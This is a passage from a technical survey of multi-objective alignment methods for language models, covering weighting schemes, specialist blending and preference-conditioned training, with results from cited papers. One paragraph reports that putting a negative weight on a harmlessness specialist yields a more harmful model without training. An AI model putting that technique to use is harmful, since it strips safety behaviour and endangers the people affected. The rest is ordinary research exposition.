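The smooth maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most μ log m for m objectives, or 0.07 for two objectives with μ = 0.1. Every objective contributes to every update. For convex problems, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the optimum is proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preferences as input, reports that the smooth form gave the most reliable hypervolume on fronts with deep dents. The ideal point is normally unknown during training, so the benchmark uses a running estimate.

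### Constraints on the other objectives

Another way to reach a dent is to maximise one objective and set minimum levels for the rest:

maximise E[r₁] subject to E[rᵢ] ≥ cᵢ for every other objective i

If we require a harmlessness of at least 0.4 and allow only single responses, B and C qualify, and C is more helpful. If the requirement applies to the average instead, a policy that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time also qualifies, with an average harmlessness of 0.4 and an average helpfulness of 0.6. Applying the minimum to every response rules this policy out.

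Minimum levels are easier to interpret than weights, but people have to know what is achievable before they can set them. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out that it's hard to say in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. Their method instead limits the influence of each objective. At each step, the algorithm improves the policy for each objective k alone, keeping the result within a KL divergence of εₖ from the current policy. It then fits one new policy to all of these separate improvements. A larger εₖ gives objective k more influence. Multiplying a reward by ten makes no difference because the limit on the change stays the same, so the method avoids the problem of units that affects weighted sums.

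### Weights that change during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues keep the weighted sum but let training adjust it, in two ways. For users with known priorities, they leave the weights alone and multiply the total reward by 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV), where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model adds to the results so far. The multiplier is 0.5 when the model adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. For users without stated priorities, the weights themselves change. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the weight on objective i by a factor that grows with

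Iᵢ = ∇Jᵢ · Σₖ ∇Jₖ

and rescales the weights to sum to one. Here ∇Jᵢ is the gradient for objective i, the direction in which the parameters should move to improve it. An objective gains weight if it still has a lot to learn and if learning it also helps the others.

In their main experiments, Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They compared their methods with three fixed weightings under three reinforcement learning algorithms. Under GRPO, one of these algorithms, the gradient-based method scored 0.836 for accuracy and 0.980 for clarity, and its responses averaged 650 tokens (words or pieces of words). The fixed weightings had similar accuracy but lower clarity, and their responses averaged at least 831 tokens. Across the three algorithms, the gradient-based method took about six fewer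 training steps, out of roughly 70, to reach its best results.

These gains don't show that changing the weights reached a trade-off that no weighted sum can reach. Nothing can beat the true optimum of a positively weighted sum on every objective, so where the new method beat a fixed weighting on all three, the fixed-weight run must have stopped short of its own optimum. The fixed-weight results also depended heavily on other training settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, which differed between the tests of the two methods.

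| GRPO training | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based weights | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed weights favouring brevity and clarity, same tests | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| The same fixed weights, tests of the hypervolume method | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

With the other settings, fixed weights nearly matched the gradient-based method. The hypervolume method improved all three measures in some comparisons but lowered accuracy in others.

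*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, is more cautious. It found that the choice of formula for combining objectives helped with one model and hardly at all with another. The paper compared nine methods, including weighted sums, smooth Tchebycheff, a constraint method and changing weights. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of them made answers shorter and clearer but lost accuracy during training, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, seven improved all three qualities, and only the plain weighted sum lost accuracy.

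Lu and Jiang attribute part of the problem to the training process. In a small training step, an objective improves if the responses with higher total scores also tend to score higher on that objective. Brevity is easy to learn and can dominate the total, and accuracy then stalls or falls. Their method raises an objective's weight when the link between its score and the total becomes too weak. On one set of mathematics problems, final accuracy was 0.435 with this method and 0.358 with a plain weighted sum. Accuracy still fell from its peak, by 0.101 with their method and 0.149 with the weighted sum.

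### The same limit in a steerable model

Making the weights an input doesn't let a weighted sum reach more trade-offs. For each w, a steerable model can at best match the best fixed-weight policy on that training objective. If no weights select C, no setting of the steerable model will make it favour C, even after perfect training. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) presents a way to steer a generative model through the random noise it starts from. With weighted sums, its guarantee covers only the part of the front that supporting lines or planes can touch, a limit the paper attributes to the weighted sum rather than the steering.

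Developers can train a steerable model on a formula other than a weighted sum, as the *GraphAllocBench* experiments do with smooth Tchebycheff. In *Learning Where to Steer*, four formulas produced fronts of about the same quality, although the coverage guarantee applies only to weighted sums so far. Tchebycheff also takes more computation there, because the method has to redo part of the calculation for every new setting. With a weighted sum, it can compute a component for each objective once and recombine the components for any weights.

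## Can a few specialist models be blended instead?

Developers can train a specialist language model for each objective and blend the specialists when someone asks for a particular trade-off. With four objectives, this takes four training runs, instead of the 286 needed to train a model for each point on a grid of weights in steps of 0.1. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for harmlessness and helpfulness, two specialists took 18.5 GPU hours, compared with 102 for eleven fixed-weight models.

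Developers can blend either the specialists' predictions or their parameters. Blending predictions makes the model slower to use, but under a KL penalty the blend can in theory match a model trained for exactly the requested weights.

### Why blending log-probabilities can be exact

The logarithm of the exact solution for weights w is

log π_w(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + w·r(x, y) / β − log Z_w(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. Apart from that term, the log-probability of a response is linear in the weights.

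A perfectly trained specialist for objective i is the solution with all the weight on that objective, so rᵢ replaces w·r in its formula. Now multiply each specialist's log-probability by the user's weight for its objective, and add the results. Because the weights sum to one, the reference terms add up to log π_ref and the reward terms add up to w·r / β. The total is log π_w plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant disappears when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. For two specialists, this gives

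π_w(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ × π₂(y|x)^w₂

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, credit this observation to Liu and colleagues. Here is the blend for equal weights in the locked-car example with β = 0.25.

| Response | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Square root of the product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full instructions) | 0.721 | 0.013 | 0.098 | 0.212 |
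| B (refusal) | 0.013 | 0.721 | 0.098 | 0.212 |
| C (referral) | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.576 |

The blend's expected rewards are (0.64, 0.64), exactly what training for equal weights would give. Each specialist gives the referral only 27% of the time, but the blend gives it 58% of the time. This is because the referral is fairly likely under both specialists, while each of the other responses is very unlikely under one of them. Choosing a specialist by coin toss would average the probabilities instead of their logarithms, and the expected rewards would be only (0.57, 0.57), slightly less than the reference policy's (0.58, 0.58).

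The same algebra makes the KL coefficient adjustable. Blending a specialist with the reference policy, with weights γ and 1 − γ, produces the optimum for a coefficient of β / γ. The algebra also shows that training specialists with different values of β can skew the blend. If the helpfulness specialist were trained with half the β of the other one, helpfulness would count double.

### Blending one token at a time

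The formula applies to whole responses, which are too numerous to list. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the next token instead. At each step, every specialist assigns a log-probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. The system multiplies each specialist's log-probabilities by the user's weight for that specialist, adds them up for each token, and picks the token with the highest total.

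This is only an approximation. Suppose the full instructions and the referral both begin with "Sure" and the refusal begins with "Sorry". If we blend the specialists' probabilities for the first word, sample a word, and then blend their probabilities for what follows, we get a refusal 16% of the time instead of the correct 21%. The exact formula gives "Sure" a lower probability because the two specialists continue so differently after it, and blending only the first-word probabilities doesn't account for that difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may hurt performance.

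The method also multiplies the memory and computation needed for every answer, because all the specialists have to stay in memory and run for each token. Wang and colleagues timed a similar blend of one specialist with the reference policy, and it took nearly twice as long as a single model. Storing the specialists as small adapters on a shared network saves memory, but the system still has to run each of them.

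The specialists can be quite different networks, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the blend solved 45% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 42% for the coding model alone. With roughly equal weights, it solved only 22%, fewer than any of the three models alone.

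Weights can be negative. Shi and colleagues put a weight of 5 on a helpfulness specialist and −4 on a harmlessness specialist. The blend's average harmlessness score was −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the helpfulness specialist alone, and the blend enthusiastically answered a question about burning down a house. Anyone who can run a safety specialist and set the weights can therefore use it to make a more harmful model without any training.

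### Responses that no specialist gives

The exact result depends on the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues show why with a problem that has the same three pairs of rewards as the locked-car example. Without a penalty, the helpfulness specialist always gives full instructions and the harmlessness specialist always refuses. The best policy for equal weights always gives the referral, but the referral has zero probability under both specialists, so it has zero probability under any mixture of them. Averaging the specialists' parameters also failed when Wang and colleagues tried it on this problem, but a network trained on many weightings learned the right answer.

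Shi and colleagues use a similar example to rule out every other way of blending. Suppose one possible referral scores 0.5 on both objectives and another scores 0 on both. Without a KL penalty, the specialists never give either referral, so they are the same whichever one is better, and no method that uses only the specialists can determine which to give. With a KL penalty, the better referral is more likely under both specialists, and the blend can use that difference.

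With a weak penalty, the formula is still exact, but small errors in the specialists can cause large errors in the blend. At β = 0.05, perfect specialists give the referral 0.7% of the time, while their blend gives it 99% of the time. The blend's usual answer thus depends on the probability of a response that the specialists rarely produce in training. If both specialists make the referral a hundred times less likely than they should, each loses only 0.0003 on its own training objective, which is too little to notice. But the blend then gives the referral only 43% of the time and loses 0.09 on the objective for equal weights, nearly 300 times as much.

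Wang and colleagues prove a general bound on such losses. If each specialist is within ε of the best score on its own objective, the blend's loss is at most ε times a factor that grows with the largest ratio between the two specialists' probabilities for the same response. In the locked-car example this ratio is 55 at β = 0.25 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. If one specialist can give a response that the other never gives, the ratio is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. For the bound to be useful, any response that one specialist might give must also be reasonably likely under the other.

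The factor also includes the inverse square of the smallest probability of any response that matters. This is astronomically large for long texts, so the bound can't predict how much a real blend will lose. It does suggest that specialists are easier to blend when they stay close to the reference policy. Shi and colleagues' own bound also suggests this, since it grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the reference policy to the specialists.

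### Averaging the parameters

Ramé, Couairon and colleagues avoid running several models at once. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), they multiply each specialist's parameters by the user's weight for its objective and add them up:

θ_w = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_mθ_m

The blend is a single network, so it runs as fast as one specialist. The specialists stay in storage, and the system computes a new average whenever the reward weights change. The specialists must share the same architecture and starting model.

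Shi and colleagues point out that if the specialists differ only in their final linear layer, averaging their parameters is equivalent to averaging their scores. Averaging parameters in other layers can break the model, even when the specialists behave identically. For example, an attention layer compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of two matrices, so flipping the sign of both matrices doesn't change the result. But averaging the original matrices with the flipped ones gives zero, and the layer can no longer compare tokens.

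Specialists that start from the same model are unlikely to differ in this way. The method relies on linear mode connectivity, the empirical observation that networks fine-tuned from a common start can often be averaged without a drop in performance. But Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, there are cases where no average of the specialists' parameters gives the best policy.

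### Specialists trained on mixtures

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate a further problem with a toy model that has just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so their equal average is (2, 0). The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), because an error in y lowers the second reward four times as much as the first. The average's weighted reward is 0.9 below the best possible. The user's weights reflect how much each reward matters, but not how sharply it falls as the parameters move.

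Bone Soups therefore trains each model on a mixture of rewards, giving a share b to its main objective and the rest to the others. With b = 0.6, the two models in the example average to (2, −0.58), whose weighted reward is only 0.0006 below the best.

The system then has to convert the user's weights, because neither model represents a pure objective any more. For a weight of w on the first objective, the model that favours it gets a coefficient of

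(w − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1)

and the other model gets the remainder. When w = b, the coefficient is 1 and the system uses the first model as it stands. Higher weights take the system outside the range between the two models. At w = 1 and b = 0.6, the coefficients are 3 and −2, which in the toy example gives (1, 0.06) when the true optimum is (1, 1). That costs 0.87 in reward, whereas Rewarded Soups gets this end exactly right.

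With language models, Xie and colleagues found the reverse. In question answering, the extrapolated ends scored higher than specialists trained on a single reward, even on the specialists' own objectives. They attribute this to training being more stable on a mixture of rewards. With a single reward, the KL divergence rose sharply and they had to stop early, while with a mixture they could train longer.

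| Method | What it stores | What runs for each token | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | One specialist per objective | One averaged model | Same architecture and starting model |
| Multi-objective decoding | One specialist per objective | Every specialist | Same tokens; for exact results, also the same reference policy and β |
| Bone Soups | One model per objective, trained on a mixture | One averaged model | Same architecture and starting model, and a suitable b |

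To choose b, Xie and colleagues train with b set to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps and keep the value with the highest hypervolume. For question answering with T5-large, the best value in these short runs was 0.6 for all three pairs of objectives. Full training runs gave the following hypervolumes.

| Objectives | Rewarded Soups | b = 0.6 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
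| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the choice of b makes little difference. Every value did beat Rewarded Soups in these tests, although the best value differed for each pair. Lee and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they trained an assistant, with the front collapsing for some values of b, especially 0.6. This may be because the conversion formula divides by 2b − 1. As w goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves five times the distance between the two models at b = 0.6, but only 1.7 times at b = 0.8. Any training errors in the difference between the models grow by the same factor.

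The two tests aren't directly comparable. Xie and colleagues based their case for 0.6 on question answering with a different model. Lee and colleagues also left out a final step that pushes the blend further from the starting model, because the released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. Their result doesn't refute the question-answering figures, but it makes it hard to believe that b rarely matters.

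### How well blends have worked

*Rewarded soups* concluded in 2023 that the method "efficiently yields Pareto-optimal solutions through weight interpolation after training". In 2024, Wang and colleagues got less favourable results when they used small T5 models to summarise news articles under three rewards. Rewarded Soups did best when all the weight was on one reward, where it uses only the specialist for that reward. When the weight was split between rewards, it did worse than a model trained on the whole range of weights.

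In Shi and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 7B, blending the models' predictions beat averaging their parameters for every pair among helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, blending predictions gave a 12.8% higher overall reward. Separately trained models still had better trade-offs between harmlessness and humour. These comparisons measure only reward. Shi and colleagues couldn't measure the method's KL divergence from the reference policy because it always picks the top-scoring token, and they offer sample responses as evidence that the text had not drifted far.

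Xie and colleagues reported in 2025 that Bone Soups outperformed both multi-objective decoding and Rewarded Soups. For helpfulness and harmlessness, its hypervolume was 1.24, compared with 1.08 for multi-objective decoding and 1.06 for Rewarded Soups. For Reddit summaries, the figures were 1.12, 0.62 and 0.61, respectively. The evaluation used only reward models and GPT-4 as judges.

Jiang and colleagues (2026) used plain parameter averaging as a baseline for SURF. In Deep Sea Treasure, the blends were almost evenly spaced, with the largest gap only 1.04 times the smallest, but they lay off the Pareto front. Their hypervolume, in thousandths, was 3.10, compared with 3.87 for SURF. Separate training at evenly spaced weights reached only 1.83 because its solutions were unevenly spaced. In Fishwood, all three methods scored nearly the same. In a third task, where an underpowered car has to rock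 back and forth to climb a hill, parameter averaging had a hypervolume of 330, compared with 890 for evenly spaced weights.

Averaging did much worse on the Reddit summarisation test with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its hypervolume was 0.75, compared with 3.76 for separately trained models at evenly spaced weights, and the largest gap between neighbouring blends was about 161 times the smallest. Leaving the KL penalty out of the scores barely changed the comparison, with hypervolumes of 0.95 and 4.00. The difference is far larger than the variation of about 0.3 between batches of prompts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that averaging adapters may be unreliable for these two objectives, especially with such a small model and so little training.

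## How does a single model take a preference as input?

Developers can train one model at many different reward weights and give it the weights as an input. Researchers call such a model steerable, or a preference-conditioned policy. Blending specialist models takes little compute because developers never train at the intermediate weights, but then training can't correct a blend that works badly there.

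### A different training objective

A fixed-weight model's policy, π(y|x), depends only on the prompt. A steerable model's policy, π(y|x, w), also depends on the weights. For each training prompt, the algorithm draws a weight vector w from a preference distribution p, gives it to the model, and uses the same w to score the response. The aim is to maximise the average over these draws:

E_{w∼p} [ E[w·r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x, w), π_ref) ]

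The model has to receive the same weights that are used to score its answers. If the algorithm drew weights at random but didn't give them to the model, the model would answer the same way whatever the weights were. Its average weighted reward would then equal its reward at the average weights, so at best it would match the fixed-weight model for those average weights.

In the locked-car example with β = 0.25 and weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1, that model would score 0.61 on the new objective, compared with 0.58 for the reference policy and 0.68 for a model that responded perfectly to every weight. So more than two-thirds of the possible improvement comes from using the weights. If the drawn weights were all close to 0.5, using them would improve the score much less. Training would then do little to prevent collapse, in which a steerable model behaves almost the same whatever weights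 it receives.

In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) tested the two roles of w separately. Their method, LambdaMix, trains a small adapter for each objective and mixes the adapters in proportion to the weights. They trained four versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the full method, the adapter mixture and the reward weights changed together during training. The other three versions kept one or both fixed at equal weights. They then ran every version at the same eleven mixtures and measured the gap between each version's highest and lowest average scores.

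| What changed during training | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights together | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Reward weights only | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Changing only one of the two gave hardly any more control than changing neither. Changing both made the range at least eleven times as wide. On math problems and on rewriting comments, changing both again gave a much wider range than changing one.

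### Can one set of parameters serve every preference?

If the model could respond to each weight vector w independently, maximising the average would also maximise the objective at every w. But every w shares the same parameters, so improving the model at one may make it worse at another. For the method to succeed, a single set of parameters must score within a small ε of the best possible score at every w. Lee and colleagues call this condition simultaneous realisability.

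In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove that maximising the average recovers the whole Pareto front for almost every preference. They assume that the model can reach the best score for any weights and that, at any given weights, it can represent every probability distribution over responses. They describe both assumptions as easy to satisfy, which is hard to accept for a model that trains only a small adapter on a frozen network. Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that the averaged objective has the right optimum, but not that training will find it.

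There are two reasons to expect one network to come close to the exact solution for each set of weights. First, these solutions all use the same rewards and differ only in how they combine them, so a network that has learned what makes an answer helpful or harmless can use that knowledge at every weight. Second, with a KL penalty, the best policy changes gradually with the weights, so training at a weight of 0.6 also helps at 0.65.

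A weak penalty makes the task harder because the model has to respond much more sharply to the same change in its input. In the locked-car example, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.7 to 0.8 should raise the share of full instructions from 41% to 52% with β = 0.25, and from 27% to 73% with β = 0.05.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Reinforcement learning researchers used reward weights as an input long before anyone did so with language models. In 2011, Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli added the weights to the inputs of a function that estimates the long-term value of each action, so one learning run covered every weighting. In 2019, Runzhe Yang and colleagues did something similar with deep networks, and their trained agents could adapt to new weights.

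Dosovitskiy and Djolonga applied the idea outside reinforcement learning in 2020, calling it loss-conditional training. They randomly varied the coefficients of a network's training loss and gave the network those coefficients as an input. In 2021, Navon and colleagues used a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's parameters, to produce a complete model for a given preference.

Generating a whole language model this way is impractical. Zhong and colleagues point out that even a small adapter for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca-7B has nearly 20 million parameters. In *HyperDPO*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues use the word hypernetwork more loosely, for any network that takes the preference weights as an extra input. For ranking web pages, they attach the weights to the input of a small transformer. For language models, they put learned vectors in front of the prompt and use the weights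 to mask parts of those vectors.

### One training step in Conditional Language Policy

Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Wang and colleagues developed at Google, combines loss-conditional training with the parameter averaging of Rewarded Soups. Developers choose a set of layers, S, that will depend on the preference. CLP keeps one copy of these layers for each objective and one shared copy of the rest. All the copies start with the reference model's weights.

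Each training step has five parts:

1. The algorithm draws a prompt x, a weight vector w and a number α between 0 and 1, which sets the strength of the KL penalty.
2. It mixes the copies of the chosen layers into a single set of parameters:

   θ_S = (1 − f(α)) × (w₁θ₁ + … + w_mθ_m) + f(α) × θ_ref

Here θᵢ is the copy for objective i, θ_ref is the same part of the reference model, and f is a fixed function that turns α into the reference model's share.
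3. The resulting model writes a response y.
4. The algorithm scores the response as (1 − α) w·r(x, y) − α KL, using the weights from the first part.
5. The algorithm makes the response more likely if the score is above a baseline and less likely if it is below.

The score is the usual objective, rescaled, with β = α / (1 − α). Because α is also an input, a user can later ask for a model that stays closer to the reference.

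Suppose the model gives full instructions for opening the locked car, and the baseline is 0.6. With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the response scores 0.9 before the KL penalty, and the update makes it more likely. With a weight of 0.1, it scores 0.1, and the update makes it less likely. The model can satisfy both updates only by behaving differently at the two weights.

The mixing formula promotes this from the start. Each update changes a copy in proportion to its weight, so the helpfulness copy changes most in the steps where helpfulness has the most weight. At the beginning of training, with weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the change that improves helpfulness makes up twice as much of the helpfulness copy's average update as the change that improves harmlessness. The proportions are reversed for the harmlessness copy.

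Each copy therefore learns from every objective, unlike the specialists in Rewarded Soups, and the algorithm trains the mixtures that people will use. This is why CLP learned to give the middle response in the three-response problem, where averaging separately trained specialists failed.

Wang and colleagues tested three choices of S:

- The full version copies every layer. It needs as much storage as one complete model per objective.
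- The attention-only version copies the layers that relate each token to the others, and shares the rest.
- The output-layer version copies only the final linear layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each possible next token.

The output-layer version is closest to the exact formula for blending log-probabilities. But it requires all the objectives to share the same internal features, and this version was the least steerable of the three.

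### Writing the weights in the prompt

Developers can avoid extra copies of the model by writing the reward weights as text before the user's request. All users then share the same model parameters, and the model has to learn during training how to interpret the reward weights.

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes MO-ODPO, a method that gives the model the preference as a short instruction. The instruction lists each objective's name and its drawn weight, rounded to one decimal place. The model writes two responses, and reward models, which are not given the instruction, score both on every objective. The algorithm computes the weighted sum of each response's scores, and the response with the higher total becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO update.

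The update depends only on which response has the higher total. At a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, the locksmith referral scores 0.75 and full instructions score 0.7. At a weight of 0.8, the referral still scores 0.75, but full instructions score 0.8 and win. Each of these narrow wins counts as much as a win by 0.8 to 0.2. Gupta and colleagues scale each reward to roughly between 0 and 1, so they need some idea beforehand of the values it usually takes.

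*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOC, which also puts the weights before the prompt, with a tag for each reward. MOC draws the weights from eleven preset weightings, in steps of 0.1, and trains with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Alongside the weighted reward, MOC's second goal is to keep the average rewards numerically close to the weights. MOC adds a penalty if the mean squared difference exceeds a threshold. At each step, it recalculates how much each goal should count, looking for an update that improves both.

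This penalty also uses the weights as target scores, so the scale of the rewards matters a great deal. In the locked-car example, equal weights would give a target of (0.5, 0.5). A policy that always gave the referral would earn (0.75, 0.75), a mean squared difference of 0.0625. With a threshold below that, MOC would penalise the policy for being too helpful and too harmless. He and colleagues accept that a higher reward isn't always better, because they aim to match what the user asked for. But a user who sets equal weights probably wants the two qualities to matter equally, and wouldn't want both to be worse than necessary.

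### Asking for scores instead of weights

Other methods put target scores directly in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which Rui Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on responses that reward models have already scored. It adds each response's scores to the prompt and trains the model to reproduce the response. A user can then request a helpfulness of 0.8 and a harmlessness of 0.6, and the model should write a response like those that received these scores in the training data. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues published in 2023, does the same with ratings of a response's attributes.

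This kind of supervised training is simpler than reinforcement learning, but people need to know which scores are possible. In the locked-car example, no response earns (1, 1), so the model has no example to learn from for that request. According to Lee and colleagues, RiC needs the range of each reward and a function that converts a user's weights into target scores.

Training a model to reproduce scored responses also does little to make it write better ones, although RiC adds rounds in which the model writes new responses and trains on the best. In Gupta and colleagues' summarisation test, RiC covered a wide range of trade-offs early in training but then stopped improving. After one pass through the data, MO-ODPO covered a narrow range but achieved higher rewards, and its range widened considerably with more training.

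### Building the weights into adapters

Panacea puts the weights inside the network without copying whole layers. An ordinary low-rank adapter adds a simple matrix to a layer's frozen matrix W₀. Panacea builds this addition from pieces of the form uvᵀ, each the product of one column of numbers and one row:

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ + s(w₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + w_m a_m b_mᵀ)

The k pieces with the coefficients σ are the same for every preference. Each of the m pieces on the right belongs to one objective, and the user's weight for that objective sets its strength. Training adjusts all the columns and rows, the coefficients σ, and a separate scaling factor s for each matrix. The scaling matters because the learned σ values were typically between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than an unscaled weight such as 0.5.

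Zhong and colleagues argue that even two or three pieces per matrix, one for each objective, can have a substantial effect on a large model. They base this on Alpaca-7B, which performed about as well with four pieces per matrix as when they fine-tuned all its parameters. They also train Panacea with Tchebycheff scalarisation instead of a weighted sum.

LambdaMix gives each objective a larger adapter. It adds w₁B₁A₁ + … + w_mB_mA_m, times a constant, to each layer it adapts, and each product BᵢAᵢ has rank at most eight. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses with the same preference weights w₁, …, w_m. Before combining the rewards, the algorithm standardises each one across the eight responses by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the effect of the weights depend less on the units of the rewards. But, as Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge, training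 then doesn't necessarily maximise any fixed weighted sum of the original rewards.

In CLP, Panacea and LambdaMix, each objective has its own learned change to the network, and the objective's weight scales that change. CLP fits this description because its weights sum to one, so its mixture of copies equals the reference parameters plus a weighted sum of each copy's difference from them. The change can be a full-rank matrix in CLP, but it has rank at most eight in LambdaMix and rank one in Panacea.

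| Method | Where the preference enters | What developers need beforehand | What they store |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | Mixture of layers | A choice of layers | One copy of those layers per objective, and one copy of the rest |
| MO-ODPO | Weights in the prompt | Rough reward ranges | One model |
| MOC | Weights in the prompt | Preset weightings, and rewards on a scale comparable to the weights | One model |
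| RiC and SteerLM | Target scores in the prompt | Scored responses and achievable score ranges | One model |
| Panacea | Strength of pieces in an adapter | The number of objectives | One adapter, with a piece per objective in each matrix |
| LambdaMix | Mixture of adapters | The number of objectives | One adapter per objective |

The choice also affects how easily a company can run the model. Gupta and colleagues argue that mixing parameters for every request takes a lot of computation when users want different weights, even with small adapters. Wang and colleagues reply, in effect, that CLP mixes them only once, before generating the response. That works well for an operator who keeps the same weights all day. With prompting, people with different preferences can share one set of parameters, but the instruction takes up part of the prompt, and results can depend on its wording.

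### How the interfaces compared in 2024

Wang and colleagues compared CLP with prompting on news summarisation, using versions of T5, a family of small language models. They trained both methods on the same randomly drawn reward weights, so the methods differed mainly in how the weights entered the model. The rewards measured factual consistency, overlap with a human-written summary, and general quality. Short summaries tended to score higher on factual consistency, while longer, more detailed ones tended to score higher on the other two.

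The effect of prompting depended heavily on model size. With a 60-million-parameter T5, prompting produced nearly the same rewards at every weight, while with 770 million parameters the results were much more spread out. The full and attention-only versions of CLP were steerable at both sizes.

Prompting also took longer to learn. The full and attention-only versions responded clearly to the weights after 10,000 training steps, but prompting needed 60,000. Even after 90,000, it was less steerable than full CLP had been at 10,000. The output-layer version was also slow. Combining parameter mixing with weights in the prompt slightly widened the range for one pair of rewards and made little difference for another.

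The attention-only version offered the best compromise, being nearly as steerable as the full version with about 20% of the extra memory. For three objectives and a 220-million-parameter T5, the full version adds about 440 million parameters, so the attention-only version would add roughly 90 million.

Wang and colleagues also used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a much larger model, to compare summaries from the 770-million-parameter models. It chose the more concise summary when the weights favoured factual consistency, and the better one when they favoured quality. The full version of parameter mixing had a win rate 11.6% higher than prompting's, and the attention-only version's was 16.5% higher. Increasing model size helped prompting, but parameter mixing still did better at 770 million parameters.

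### Prompting with larger models

Later studies show that prompting can work well. Gupta and colleagues used MO-ODPO to train the XS and XXS sizes of Google's PaLM 2, and both produced a wide, evenly spaced range of results. A reinforcement learning version with the same kind of instruction was less steerable, so the training algorithm matters as well as the interface. The preference distribution also matters, because MO-ODPO collapsed with some distributions.

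He and colleagues trained Llama models with MOC and tested them on two pairs of objectives. For both pairs, the results at eleven weightings followed the requested order exactly. The model also handled weights it hadn't seen in training. These lay between weights it had seen, so the test shows that the model can interpolate within its training range.

Lee and colleagues use a plainer instruction in MAESTRO, their method for Llama 2 7B. The instruction begins with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and then describes each objective. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some when helpfulness had full weight, added advice about licences and local laws when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when harmlessness had full weight.

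Lee and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to use such instructions in general by training it on one pair of objectives and testing it on another, changing only the text. The pairs were harmlessness and helpfulness, and humour and helpfulness, so one objective was familiar in each test. The model's results covered a range four to five times as wide as those of the untrained model with the same instructions. Parameter mixing cannot take on a new objective this way, because it needs a new copy of the model or a new adapter for it.

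MAESTRO also achieved better trade-offs than Panacea, which suggests that building the weights into the network isn't always better than writing them in the prompt. But the methods also chose weights differently during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the model receives them.

In a more direct comparison by Karouzos and Aletras, prompting did much worse. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights in the prompt moved average helpfulness by only 0.300 and harmlessness by 0.379, compared with 1.931 and 1.982 for LambdaMix. Raising the weight on an objective lowered its score five times with prompting and once with LambdaMix. Karouzos and Aletras's reimplementation of Panacea had a narrower range than prompting.

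Model size can't explain this result, because the model was more than ten times as large as the largest T5 in Wang and colleagues' size comparison. The gap also didn't shrink as the model grew. MOC, which also uses the prompt, had a helpfulness range of 0.577 on the smaller Qwen3-4B, fairly close to LambdaMix's 0.787.

Short training is a more likely explanation. Each method had only 500 updates of 64 responses each. Wang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both found that prompting becomes more steerable with further training. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. It gave one number for "pku_helpfulness" and another for "pku_harmlessness" without explaining either. When Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions of the objectives from their instruction, the model covered less of the range near the extremes.

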